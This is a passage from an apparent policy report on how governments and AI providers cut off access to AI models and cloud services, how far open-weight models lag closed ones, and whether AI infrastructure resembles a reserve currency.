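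Hegseth said defence contractors would have to end all business with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic, the formal notice covered only their work on defence contracts. The military was reportedly still using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran when Anthropic sued on 9 March (Fortune (2026)). The Pentagon evidently could not replace the model immediately after blacklisting the company.

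Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it a supply-chain risk. In late March a judge in California temporarily blocked one designation and the wider government ban. In April an appeals court in Washington left the other designation in place while it considered the case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). Anthropic could then work with other agencies but not the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except Pentagon work (MeriTalk). A judge ruled against the blacklist in August, but a Pentagon official said afterwards that the company was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

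Anthropic's two limits are a good example of structural power in Strange's sense, because they applied to every military use of Claude without Anthropic having to object to particular operations. The Pentagon responded with relational power, trying to make one company change one decision. Anthropic kept its limits but lost defence business.

### Cut-offs by providers

Some providers have excluded customers without a public government order. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice that it would block their access to its API. In September 2025 Anthropic introduced its ownership test against Chinese-controlled companies, which an executive told the Financial Times would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data, and that they could use its models' answers to train competing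 models. The ban therefore served both national security and Anthropic's commercial interests.

The case of Windsurf, an American company that makes a programming tool, was more plainly commercial. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that host Claude. It regained full access about six weeks later, after OpenAI's deal had collapsed and another company had bought Windsurf.

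A provider can also disadvantage a foreign government by withholding a new model. In September 2026, Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release but gave comparable American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration. Anthropic has not explained its decision. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier, so this may have been an exception.

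### Cut-offs of cloud and office software

Cloud and office software is older than frontier models, and customers often depend on it more heavily. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner about 49 per cent owned by Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data despite paying for its licences, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It moved its email to an Indian provider and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services about eight days after suspending them, although the sanctions remained in force.

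In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It remains disputed whether Microsoft or the court disconnected the account.

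In September 2025 Microsoft also disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, this time on its own initiative. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft said its terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the Guardian's story, more than a month before Microsoft acted.

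### Coercion, safety and business reasons

The table compares the main cases. A concession is something the affected party or its supplier had to do to end or avoid the restriction.

| Case | Who acted, and how | Notice | Duration | Remedy used | Concession sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government, by a licence order to Anthropic | About 90 minutes | 19 days for Fable 5 | Talks; a customer's lawsuit | Yes, from Anthropic |
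| SK Telecom, 2026 | White House, by a request to Anthropic | None reported | Not public | None reported | None reported |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | US government, by a request to OpenAI | Before release | 13 days | Talks and testing | Yes, a limited release |
| Anthropic at the Pentagon, 2026 | Pentagon, by blacklisting its supplier | Followed a public dispute | Still in force after the August ruling, according to the Pentagon | Lawsuits | Yes, fewer limits on military use |
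| Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | Anthropic, through its terms | Immediate | Continuing | Other models | No |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Anthropic, by withdrawing capacity | Under five days | About six weeks | Other hosts of Claude | None made public |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | About eight days | Lawsuit; another email provider | None by Microsoft |
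| Criminal Court prosecutor, 2025 | US government, by sanctions; Microsoft's role disputed | Unclear | Unclear | Another email provider | Yes, from the court |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft, under its terms | Unclear | No restoration reported | Moved its data | An end to the surveillance |

One way to tell coercion from a safety measure is to ask what would have ended the restriction. The motive was probably safety if a technical repair would have been enough, but the restriction is coercive if the target has to change its policy on something else. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic is clearly coercive by this test, because the Pentagon objected to contract terms rather than to a fault in Claude. Windsurf regained access when its ownership changed, which suggests that the restriction had a business motive.

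The June order is harder to classify, but it was probably both a safety measure and a way of gaining influence over future releases, in proportions that outsiders can't determine. The government lifted it after Anthropic fixed the reported jailbreak, as it would have done with a safety measure. But Anthropic also made promises about future models, and the order covered every foreigner in the world, including staff at allied governments' testing institutes. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. That suggested it was singling out Anthropic, although its request to OpenAI two weeks later makes this less likely.

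### Whether the company or its government held the power

In all these cases except the Pentagon's, a company controlled the means of cutting off access, but its freedom to refuse varied. The Pentagon was a customer and needed Anthropic's agreement to a contract. Anthropic rejected its terms and kept most of its other business while the courts considered the matter. Three months later, Anthropic took about an hour and a half to obey the Commerce Department, a regulator that could prosecute.

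This difference supports the view that American AI developers hold power over their users largely by permission of the US government. They are freest to act when the US government has no strong opinion, as with Windsurf, or already agrees with them, as with Chinese-owned customers. Microsoft's treatment of Nayara shows that a company may still have to choose between governments, even when neither is its own. Microsoft suspended Nayara's service after European sanctions and reversed itself when it faced an Indian court.

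The cases also differ from the exclusion of Iranian banks from SWIFT, where governments wanted Iran itself to change its policy. The US government has not publicly used access to a frontier model to demand a policy change from a foreign government. SK Telecom's case suggests that the US could apply such pressure without much disruption. A request from the White House was enough, and because Mythos went to a list of named organisations, Anthropic could remove one customer without affecting the others.

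### How representative the cases are

Most of the AI cases involve Anthropic, which had an unusually bad relationship with the Trump administration and a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. A developer on better terms with the government might have settled such a dispute privately. SK Telecom's removal became public only because reporters were investigating the much larger order that followed it, so other removals may have gone unreported. Developers may also have declined to offer models to some foreign customers in case officials objected, and those decisions would be even harder to detect.

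The participants supplied most of the details, often anonymously. The government did not publish the June order, though Reuters saw a copy. Journalists also tend to report sudden shutdowns by famous companies, and rarely cover small firms whose accounts a provider closes by mistake or clinics that lose a model because the provider retires it.

Every AI model interruption with a known end date lasted less than two months, and the affected customers could switch to a slightly older model or a competitor's. No government has tried to withdraw every American frontier model from a country for a year, but doing so would give it far more power over that country than the US government had over Fable 5's users in June.

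## Evidence on how users and governments find substitutes

A customer who loses a hosted model can switch to another hosted model or to an open-weight one. In June 2026, another hosted model was enough for most people because the US government withdrew only two models. If it withdrew every American frontier model from a country, users there would probably have to use open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese.

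### How far open-weight models lag behind

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A government that relies on open-weight models but refuses to use Chinese ones is therefore almost three months further behind.

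Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by one day each day, because no better open model appeared. A hospital that downloads a model and never replaces it falls behind in the same way, although its copy still works as well as it did at first.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, compares models on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. The best open model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The leading closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

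In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short tasks, each for a particular skill, and on simulated company networks that a model must break into through a long series of steps. AISI had found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier through most of 2025, but the gap had narrowed by the middle of 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the narrower gap has broadly held since then.

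| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| General index, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | Average of the leading models | Various | 4 months |
| Cyber index, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Short cyber tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
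| Simulated networks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Newer simulated networks, December 2026 (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

Public benchmarks probably overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on those with public data and by 8 to 10 months on those with private data. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. Epoch AI also gave six models tasks from its employees' work, and the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones.

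We can't tell from a lag in months how much a user would lose. Raschka puts Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 95 days behind at its release in July. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that British and American government testers then asked K3 to exploit 41 flaws in a piece of browser software. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks. Three months can therefore make a large difference on very hard work. But a model half a year behind can still be very capable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

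A downloadable model as good as September's best may be good enough for a clinic that uses AI to check doctors' notes. The same model is a much worse substitute for a team defending a power grid against attackers who have December's best model.

### What it costs to run a large open model

Downloading Kimi K3 costs nothing, but hardly anyone owns a computer that can run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, the word fragment that a model reads or writes, but nobody can predict which ones it will need next, so all of them have to stay in fast memory. Each parameter takes up 4 bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte, so the model needs

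2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes

or 1.4 terabytes, before any memory for users' requests. An Nvidia H200 has 0.141 terabytes. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, calculates that a buyer needs two servers with eight H200s each. They cost about $740,000 to buy, or between $35,000 and $50,100 a month to rent.

Newer chips lower the cost. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) estimates that a server with eight of AMD's MI350X chips rents for about $27,800 a month. A heavy user of hosted K3 would spend at most about $750 a month, for 50 million output tokens at $15 per million, so renting the server becomes cheaper with about 37 such users. K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, probably needs similar hardware, but *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports a hosted price of $10 per million output tokens. At that price, the firm would need about 56 heavy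 users for renting to be cheaper.

Both cost estimates come from companies that sell hosted access, and neither includes the salaries of the engineers who keep the servers running. A hospital would also want a second server in case the first failed. So it makes little financial sense for a clinic with five doctors to run a large model itself.

A small state can easily afford to run K3. Moonshot recommends running it on groups of at least 64 chips, and renting 64 at Dugan's price would cost about $2.7 million a year. *Sovereign by necessity* estimates that a system for a whole government and its critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

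The servers' location matters as much as their price. Dugan's employer, the American cloud company DigitalOcean, offers the chips best suited to running K3 at sites in Atlanta, Richmond and Kansas City. A Kenyan hospital that rented them would not depend on Moonshot or American model developers, but the US government could still order DigitalOcean to cut it off.

Even a country without any AI chips could keep some AI by using cheaper fallbacks. Researchers in Montreal adapted a Chinese open model to 20 African languages. Their version has 14 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each it needs about 7 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming computer. Featherless notes that K3 itself can run on a server's ordinary memory without AI chips. At well under 11 tokens a second, this is too slow for a conversation but usable for work that can wait overnight.

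### Evidence that customers switch

Surveys from before the June order suggest that firms use several models but seldom switch suppliers. In a mid-2025 survey of about 150 technical leaders by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, 11 per cent had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same one. A survey of 100 companies by Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, found that 37 per cent used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. Some of these companies said switching was becoming harder as they built longer automated tasks around one model's behaviour. A firm that uses several suppliers for different jobs may therefore be unable to move any of those jobs quickly.

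These surveys cover mostly American companies with large technology budgets, and both investors own shares in AI developers. Neither survey asked about a government cut-off, which hardly anyone expected in 2025.

Traffic data show more movement between models. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one interface. A study of its traffic found that open-weight models handled about a third of the service's tokens by late 2025. But developers who choose OpenRouter want to be able to switch, so they switch more than others. The data also leave out companies that buy directly from the company that made the model and anyone who runs a model on their own machines.

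Token counts are also a poor measure of importance, since a company may use billions of cheap tokens to sort invoices and far fewer expensive ones to design a product. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automated tasks like invoice sorting.

In a survey of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models, mainly on American hosting services or their own hardware. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that the survey appeared in a letter from a lobby group that opposes restrictions on open models. Start-ups also have few old systems to convert, so a bank or hospital would find the change much harder.

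It is unclear whether the June order caused lasting switching. Any growth in the use of open models since then could also come from falling prices or from the spread of AI agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots. A better test would compare American and foreign customers of the same supplier before and after 12 June. Both groups saw prices fall, but only the foreign group had reason to fear another order aimed at foreigners. If foreign customers moved to open models faster than American ones, the order was probably the cause.

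### What governments have said and spent

After the June order, President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. But most of the large national programmes predate the order, so they are better evidence of a general worry about dependence than of a reaction to it.

The sums in the headlines are mostly announcements:

- The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, about three-quarters of it from private investors. It plans four or five sites with about 100,000 AI processors each.
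- Saudi Arabia plans to invest more than $100 billion through its state company HUMAIN.
- France announced €109 billion at a summit in February 2025.
- Canada committed $2 billion over five years in its 2024 budget.

In *Sovereignty by Download*, Rohozinski uses the last two figures to argue that Canada has fallen far behind. But the comparison is unfair, because the French total was mostly private pledges, including €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, while the Canadian figure is public money.

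Less is known about what governments have bought. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, though some of that went abroad. Britain increased its public AI computing capacity about tenfold within a year of publishing a plan in January 2025, mostly through Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Switzerland used its national supercomputer to train Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, and released it in September 2025.

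These are real achievements, but they are far smaller than frontier systems. Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models uses 25 to 35 times as much. A European site with 100,000 processors would have less than a fifth as many as Colossus 2, a US cluster with about 550,000.

Keeping up with the frontier also gets more expensive each year. Better methods halve the computing power needed for the same performance about every eight months. If a frontier model costs $100 million to train today, a country could match it in two years for about $12.5 million. But the cost of training frontier models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that continued, a new one would by then cost over $1.2 billion. Growth may be slowing as developers run short of electricity and capital. Even so, a country can afford to reproduce an old frontier model much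 more easily than it can keep up with new ones.

Europe has built a substitute for a free American service before. Until 2000 the United States deliberately reduced the accuracy of the civilian signal from GPS, its satellite navigation system, and afterwards it could still deny the signal in a crisis. Most EU countries were military allies of the United States, but the EU approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002. Russia restored its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Together these projects cost tens of billions of dollars.

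Galileo shows that governments will pay for a backup to an ally's service even when that service is free. Building one can take a long time, and Galileo offered its first services only in December 2016. The economics of a backup are less favourable for AI. A navigation satellite can work for more than ten years, but a frontier model is out of date within months. A phone can also use GPS and Galileo at the same time, so its owner never has to switch, whereas a hospital has to test each new model before relying on it.

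### Protections that cost less than a frontier model

*Sovereign by necessity* advises governments outside the United States and China not to try to train frontier models, and recommends several cheaper protections instead. The costs in the table are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Protection | Cost | Threat it addresses | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to American models | Mainly diplomatic concessions | Sudden withdrawal | The US government's word |
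| Running models on domestic computers | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of hosted models | Foreign chips, and usually a foreign model |
| Adapting open models to national needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect of local languages and services | The original developer, often Chinese |
| Sharing computing capacity with other countries | Varies | Costs that one country cannot bear alone | Foreign chips and the partners' cooperation |
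| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what is available | Early access to new models |

Access guarantees are the only protection here that preserves access to frontier AI. The paper suggests that governments negotiate published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. But, as in Clayton and colleagues' model, the US government might later break its promise. Governments can also have to make concessions to get a guarantee. The UAE accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips and a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus. The Netherlands could bargain from a stronger position because it could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines.

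Domestic computers protect best against a sudden cut-off. Chips that a country already has keep working after an export ban, so the country would lose computing capacity slowly, as chips failed and demand grew. A stock of chips could keep essential services running for years, but it would not let the country keep expanding its capacity.

Partners that share computing capacity can afford a larger system, but the chips still come from the same places. A supercomputer set up in India in 2026 uses American chips and Emirati funding, so India depends on two foreign governments for it. Partners also have to agree in advance on who gets priority in a crisis, when they will all want the machines at once.

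Of the protections, testing and skilled staff depend least on foreign hardware, and the others don't work without them. A ministry that has stored Kimi's weights but never run them may discover during a cut-off that its software does not work with the model. The paper therefore recommends regularly practising the switch from a hosted model to a domestic one. It also advises organisations to use two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a third option. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told national security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

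### Whether open models defeat control

The argument that open models prevent control is strongest when applied to control by the companies that develop closed models. If a firm earns 100 with the best closed model and 97 with an open one, the threat of losing the closed model is worth only 3 in Clayton and colleagues' terms. A three-month lag between closed and open models suggests that this difference in earnings is small for most office work.

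The history of encryption controls offers some support. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared free software that used them, and the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000. Rohozinski expects something similar with AI, since each new American restriction gives other countries another reason to adopt Chinese models. The theory of over-insulation also predicts this.

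But encryption runs on any computer, while a large AI model needs hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of specialised hardware. A firm that leaves OpenAI for an open model on an American cloud is safe from OpenAI but not from the US government. The Y Combinator survey suggests this arrangement is common. The firm may even have moved from a layer with good substitutes, where several companies sell models of similar quality, to one with poor substitutes.

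Open models also create some dependence on China. Moonshot could decide not to publish the next version of Kimi. Its licence for K3 also requires any company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model. The technology newsletter Interconnected points out that almost every cloud company that resells models is over that limit. Users who rent K3 from such a company therefore depend on Moonshot's consent, while a hospital that runs K3 for its own staff does not. Rohozinski also sees a subtler risk, that a company using a Chinese model to assess its exposure to China lets an interested party shape its judgement.

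The United States may restrict Chinese open models as well. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering this, a lobby group representing 179 founders and companies asked officials to base any safeguards on what a model can do and who uses it. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the original statement, and *Sovereign by necessity* reports that they were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. If the United States pressed its allies to adopt such limits, it could influence their access to both American closed models and Chinese open ones. A government can partly protect itself by storing the open models' weights on its own machines now and keeping enough chips to run them.

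On this evidence, open models greatly reduce the power of any single AI developer and moderately reduce the US government's power to cause sudden harm. They offer much less protection against a years-long restriction on chips. How far open models lag also depends on a few Chinese companies that still publish their best work. If they stopped, the leading new open-weight models might come from American companies such as Amazon, whose future releases the US government could restrict.

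## How far AI infrastructure resembles a reserve currency

The claim that AI infrastructure gives its controller the power of a currency issuer is an analogy, and it holds only where AI shares the properties that made the dollar powerful. It fails where open-weight models are available, because a user who loses access to a proprietary model can download an open one that is about three months behind, while a bank that loses access to dollar payments has no similar substitute.

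People who compare AI infrastructure to a reserve currency often compare it to oil as well. In August 2026 CME Group, which runs American futures exchanges, announced contracts on the cost of renting AI chips. One of its executives called compute "the currency of the AI age" and in the same statement likened it to oil. Compute is closer to oil, because using it consumes it, whereas a dollar passes to the next user. It is even more perishable than oil, since nobody can store an unused hour of processor time. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that the oil comparison can still help people think about what governments get when they buy "sovereign" AI as a product.

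### Seven properties compared

The table compares control over AI with the US government's control over dollar payments and reserves. "Stronger" means the property gives more power over users of AI than over users of the dollar.

| Property | Hosted models | Open-weight models | Chips the user owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from others' use | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker, except through software |
| Using several suppliers at once | Weaker | Weaker | Similar |
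| Durability | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker at first, stronger later |
| Ease of copying | Weaker | Much weaker | Stronger |
| Need for continued service | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker |
| Legal reach | Similar | Weaker | Weaker |
| Growing capability | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |

The dollar is useful almost entirely because other people accept it. A clinic's AI model would read a doctor's notes just as well if no other clinic used it. The clinic can therefore leave the model without waiting for others to move, which a bank cannot easily do with the dollar. Other users still help the clinic indirectly, because their fees pay for the next model and their use of Nvidia's software means many engineers already know it. But these users also compete with the clinic for the same processors.

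A hospital can switch AI suppliers gradually because software can send each request to a different model, whereas a trader quoting a price has to pick one currency. Chips are harder to mix, since each kind needs its own tuned code. Using several suppliers also doesn't protect against a cutoff that covers all of them. Central banks saw this in 2022, when sanctions froze Russia's euro reserves along with its dollars. Similarly, the US government could cut off a hospital's access to three different American models.

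AI chips are harder to take away than currency reserves, but they become outdated quickly. The Bank of Russia lost the use of its frozen reserves overnight, while a government with chips in its own building keeps them after an export ban. However, if the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a country that has 3 per cent of it and buys nothing more will have less than 0.1 per cent after three years. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) has separate contracts for Nvidia's H100 and its newer B200, whereas dollars issued in different years are interchangeable.

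Control over AI models is much weaker than control over a reserve currency. Any government can create a currency by law, but persuading foreigners to use it may take decades. Models are expensive to train, but anyone who has the weights can copy them for almost nothing, and the copy works whether or not others accept it. Open models are also only months behind the leading ones. Control over chips is stronger than control over a currency, because a central bank that dislikes the dollar can buy euros today, while a cloud company that loses American-designed chips has no equally good supplier able to replace them in volume.

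A hosted AI model is more like a payment service than a reserve, because it needs its provider for every answer. A bond can sit in a depository for years, and its owner needs a working payment system only when interest arrives or the bond is sold. A clinic that relied on a hosted model would notice a cut-off within minutes, but if it ran a downloaded model on its own chips, it would need only electricity and repairs to keep the model working.

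Ereli considers compute almost a textbook case of both the chokepoint and the panopticon effects. This fits hosted models, whose providers can see requests much as a correspondent bank sees payments. It doesn't fit a processor that a hospital has bought, since Nvidia cannot normally see what the hospital computes on it. Unlike dollars held at banks, chips also really do leave American jurisdiction, and the US government then has to rely on permits, customs officers and the threat of refusing the next order.

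The last property has no equivalent in currency. A dollar does much the same job as it did thirty years ago, but AI models keep improving, so a user without new ones falls behind competitors. Suppose the value of what the best model can do doubles every D months, and a user is stuck L months behind. The user loses this fraction of the value:

1 − 2^(−L/D)

A three-month lag means losing 16 per cent of the value if that value doubles every year, and 50 per cent if it doubles every three months. For users who need the extra ability, the loss can therefore grow even while the lag stays the same, although better models also make it easier to leave Nvidia's software.

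### The compute-dollar proposal

AI lacks most of the dollar's network effects, but some American strategists want to use AI to strengthen the dollar. In *Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance*, Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, starts from American agreements to sell advanced chips to state-run companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Those companies can use the chips to sell AI services worldwide in any currency they choose.

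Under Girishankar's "compute-dollar" proposal, the Commerce Department would license advanced chips only to countries that promise to settle their AI exports in dollars or dollar stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep each one worth a dollar. Those countries would also get benefits such as faster licensing, priority access to minerals and protection from Chinese economic pressure. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires American stablecoin issuers to back every dollar of tokens with a dollar of cash, short-term Treasuries or similar assets.

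Girishankar presents the compute-dollar as an explicit version of the implicit 1974 bargain with Saudi Arabia. The known terms of that bargain did not require anyone to price oil in dollars, so it has no tested precedent. Neither Gulf agreement contained a currency condition when Girishankar wrote.

### One payment under the scheme

Suppose a hospital in Berlin owes $100,000 to a company in Abu Dhabi, whose AI reads the hospital's scans on American chips.

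1. The company sends an invoice in dollars.
2. The hospital's bank exchanges euros for 100,000 stablecoins, which it buys from an existing holder or from the issuer.
3. If the issuer creates new coins, it puts the $100,000 it receives into cash or short-term Treasuries.
4. The bank sends the coins to the company, and a shared digital ledger records the transfer.
5. The company keeps the coins or exchanges them for dirhams to pay its staff. If it redeems them, the issuer has to pay out dollars and may sell Treasuries.

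The payment adds to the demand for dollars only while someone holds the new coins. The average amount held is

yearly payments × days held ÷ 365

Girishankar suggests that $10 billion of data-centre infrastructure could generate $50–100 billion of AI-enabled exports a year. This estimate seems to include the full value of products such as self-driving vehicles. At $100 billion a year, the coins would add $0.27 billion to the demand for dollars if recipients held them for one day, and $8.2 billion if they held them for 30 days.

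Stablecoins usually change hands quickly. Agarwala (2026), in *The Monetary Order of the AI Age*, reports about $27.6 trillion of transfers in 2024 and $205 billion of coins in existence in January 2025. On average, that is under three days between transfers, though many of the transfers are probably trading. At that speed, paying for $100 billion of AI exports would require only about $0.7 billion of coins. By comparison, foreigners hold some $13.5 trillion of safe dollar assets, if Jiang and colleagues' January estimate still applies.

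So the scheme would mostly create brief transactions. Lasting demand for dollars depends on someone saving in them, as Saudi Arabia did with its oil earnings, and a settlement rule cannot make an exporter save. The two Gulf states also already have a reason to hold dollars because they peg their currencies to the dollar.

Stablecoins do create lasting demand elsewhere, for reasons that have little to do with AI. People in countries such as Argentina and Nigeria save in them because they distrust their own currencies. According to Agarwala, the largest issuer, Tether, had $141 billion of exposure to US Treasuries by late 2025. Agarwala also cites Bank for International Settlements research which found that a $3.5 billion inflow into stablecoins lowers the yield on three-month Treasury bills by 0.025 to 0.035 percentage points within ten days. A sudden inflow could therefore slightly lower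 the US government's borrowing costs, and a sudden outflow could raise them.

### How Washington could enforce it

Girishankar accepts that nobody could track the currency of AI payments without explicit enforcement, but expects the stablecoin ledger to solve this. The ledger would help, but it shows only that one account paid another, not that the payment was for reading scans. It also misses every payment that companies make without stablecoins. The Abu Dhabi company could open a German subsidiary that bills the hospital in euros. Or it could sell a scanner with the AI built in, and officials would have to decide whether the whole scanner was an AI export.

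The main penalty would be to refuse the company more chips, which would deter a company that was expanding much more than one that already had all the chips it needed. Buyers may also resist, since the Berlin hospital never signed the chip licence. Rohozinski notes that transactions need not settle in dollars where trade increasingly runs to China. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, the first two countries covered by the compute-dollar, would be giving up an alternative they helped develop called mBridge, a platform on which central banks exchange digital currencies directly. Agarwala reports that it had handled about $55.5 billion by early 2026.

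The currency condition would also use up some of Washington's power over chips. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a company that would lose 30 without American chips will accept demands that cost it up to 30. If settling in dollars costs it 5, Washington's other demands, including any promise to keep the chips away from China, can cost it at most 25. Giving up that leverage for a few billion dollars of extra demand looks like a poor exchange.

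### The tokendollar and futures on computing power

In CSIS's *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar*, Benjamin Jensen, also of CSIS, makes a broader proposal to price AI work worldwide in dollars per token a model processes. Financial companies would build a market around that price. Firms could use futures to fix their AI costs in advance, bonds could finance data centres against contracted sales, and insurers could cover outages. Stablecoins would settle the contracts. Jonathan Ross of Nvidia has made a related case for a "token dollar", according to TBPN Digest's *The 'token dollar'* (2026).

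A token is a poor unit for such a market because a thousand tokens from the best model can be worth far more than the same number from a small one. Jensen partly addresses this by asking for measures that price verified AI work rather than raw output. The exchanges have avoided the problem by basing contracts on the hourly rent of a particular chip. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* specifies contracts of 730 GPU-hours each, or one processor for a month, available up to three years ahead.

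Suppose a company that will need an H100 next June buys a contract at $2.50 an hour. If the average rent that month is $3 an hour, the company pays $2,190 for the processor instead of the $1,825 it expected, and the contract pays it the $365 difference. Because the contract pays only cash and delivers no computing time, it protects a buyer from a price rise but not from a cut-off, such as a hospital losing access to the model it uses to read scans.

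CME had planned to start trading these contracts on 5 October 2026, but *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME would not have approval by then from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. By 29 October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its questions about such contracts and was still weighing its approach (Srinivasan (2026), *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Intercontinental Exchange, a rival exchange operator, plans contracts based on a different price index (GARP (2026)), so the market has not yet settled on one reference price even for chips.

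Jensen's most original suggestion is to give allies extra access to AI in an emergency. The dollar system has something similar. In the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve lent foreign central banks more than $500 billion at the peak, which it could do because it creates dollars. The United States can't create processors in the same way, so unless it kept some idle, lending them to allies would leave fewer for its own users.

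### Whether pricing in dollars makes the dollar dominant

Both proposals assume that the dollar gains power when people price something important in it. The obvious objection is that dollar pricing is mostly a result of the dollar's dominance. American AI companies charge in dollars because they pay for most of their chips, electricity and engineers in dollars, and because foreign customers can easily get dollars.

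Agarwala accepts the popular petrodollar story but also gives an argument for this objection. Agarwala argues that no arrangement about a commodity can replace the ability to issue safe debt to foreigners on a large scale. A rival to the dollar would need a government willing to borrow as much as the United States does. If that is right, pricing every AI service in euros would do little to make the euro dominant.

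Dollar pricing still has some effect, because firms that buy in dollars have a reason to sell in dollars. That reason is stronger when dollar purchases take up more of their revenue. The Korean manufacturer had a strong reason, because its dollar-priced parts cost 60 of every 100 it earned. If a firm spends 2 of every 100 it earns on AI, a 10 per cent rise in the dollar adds only 0.2 to its costs.

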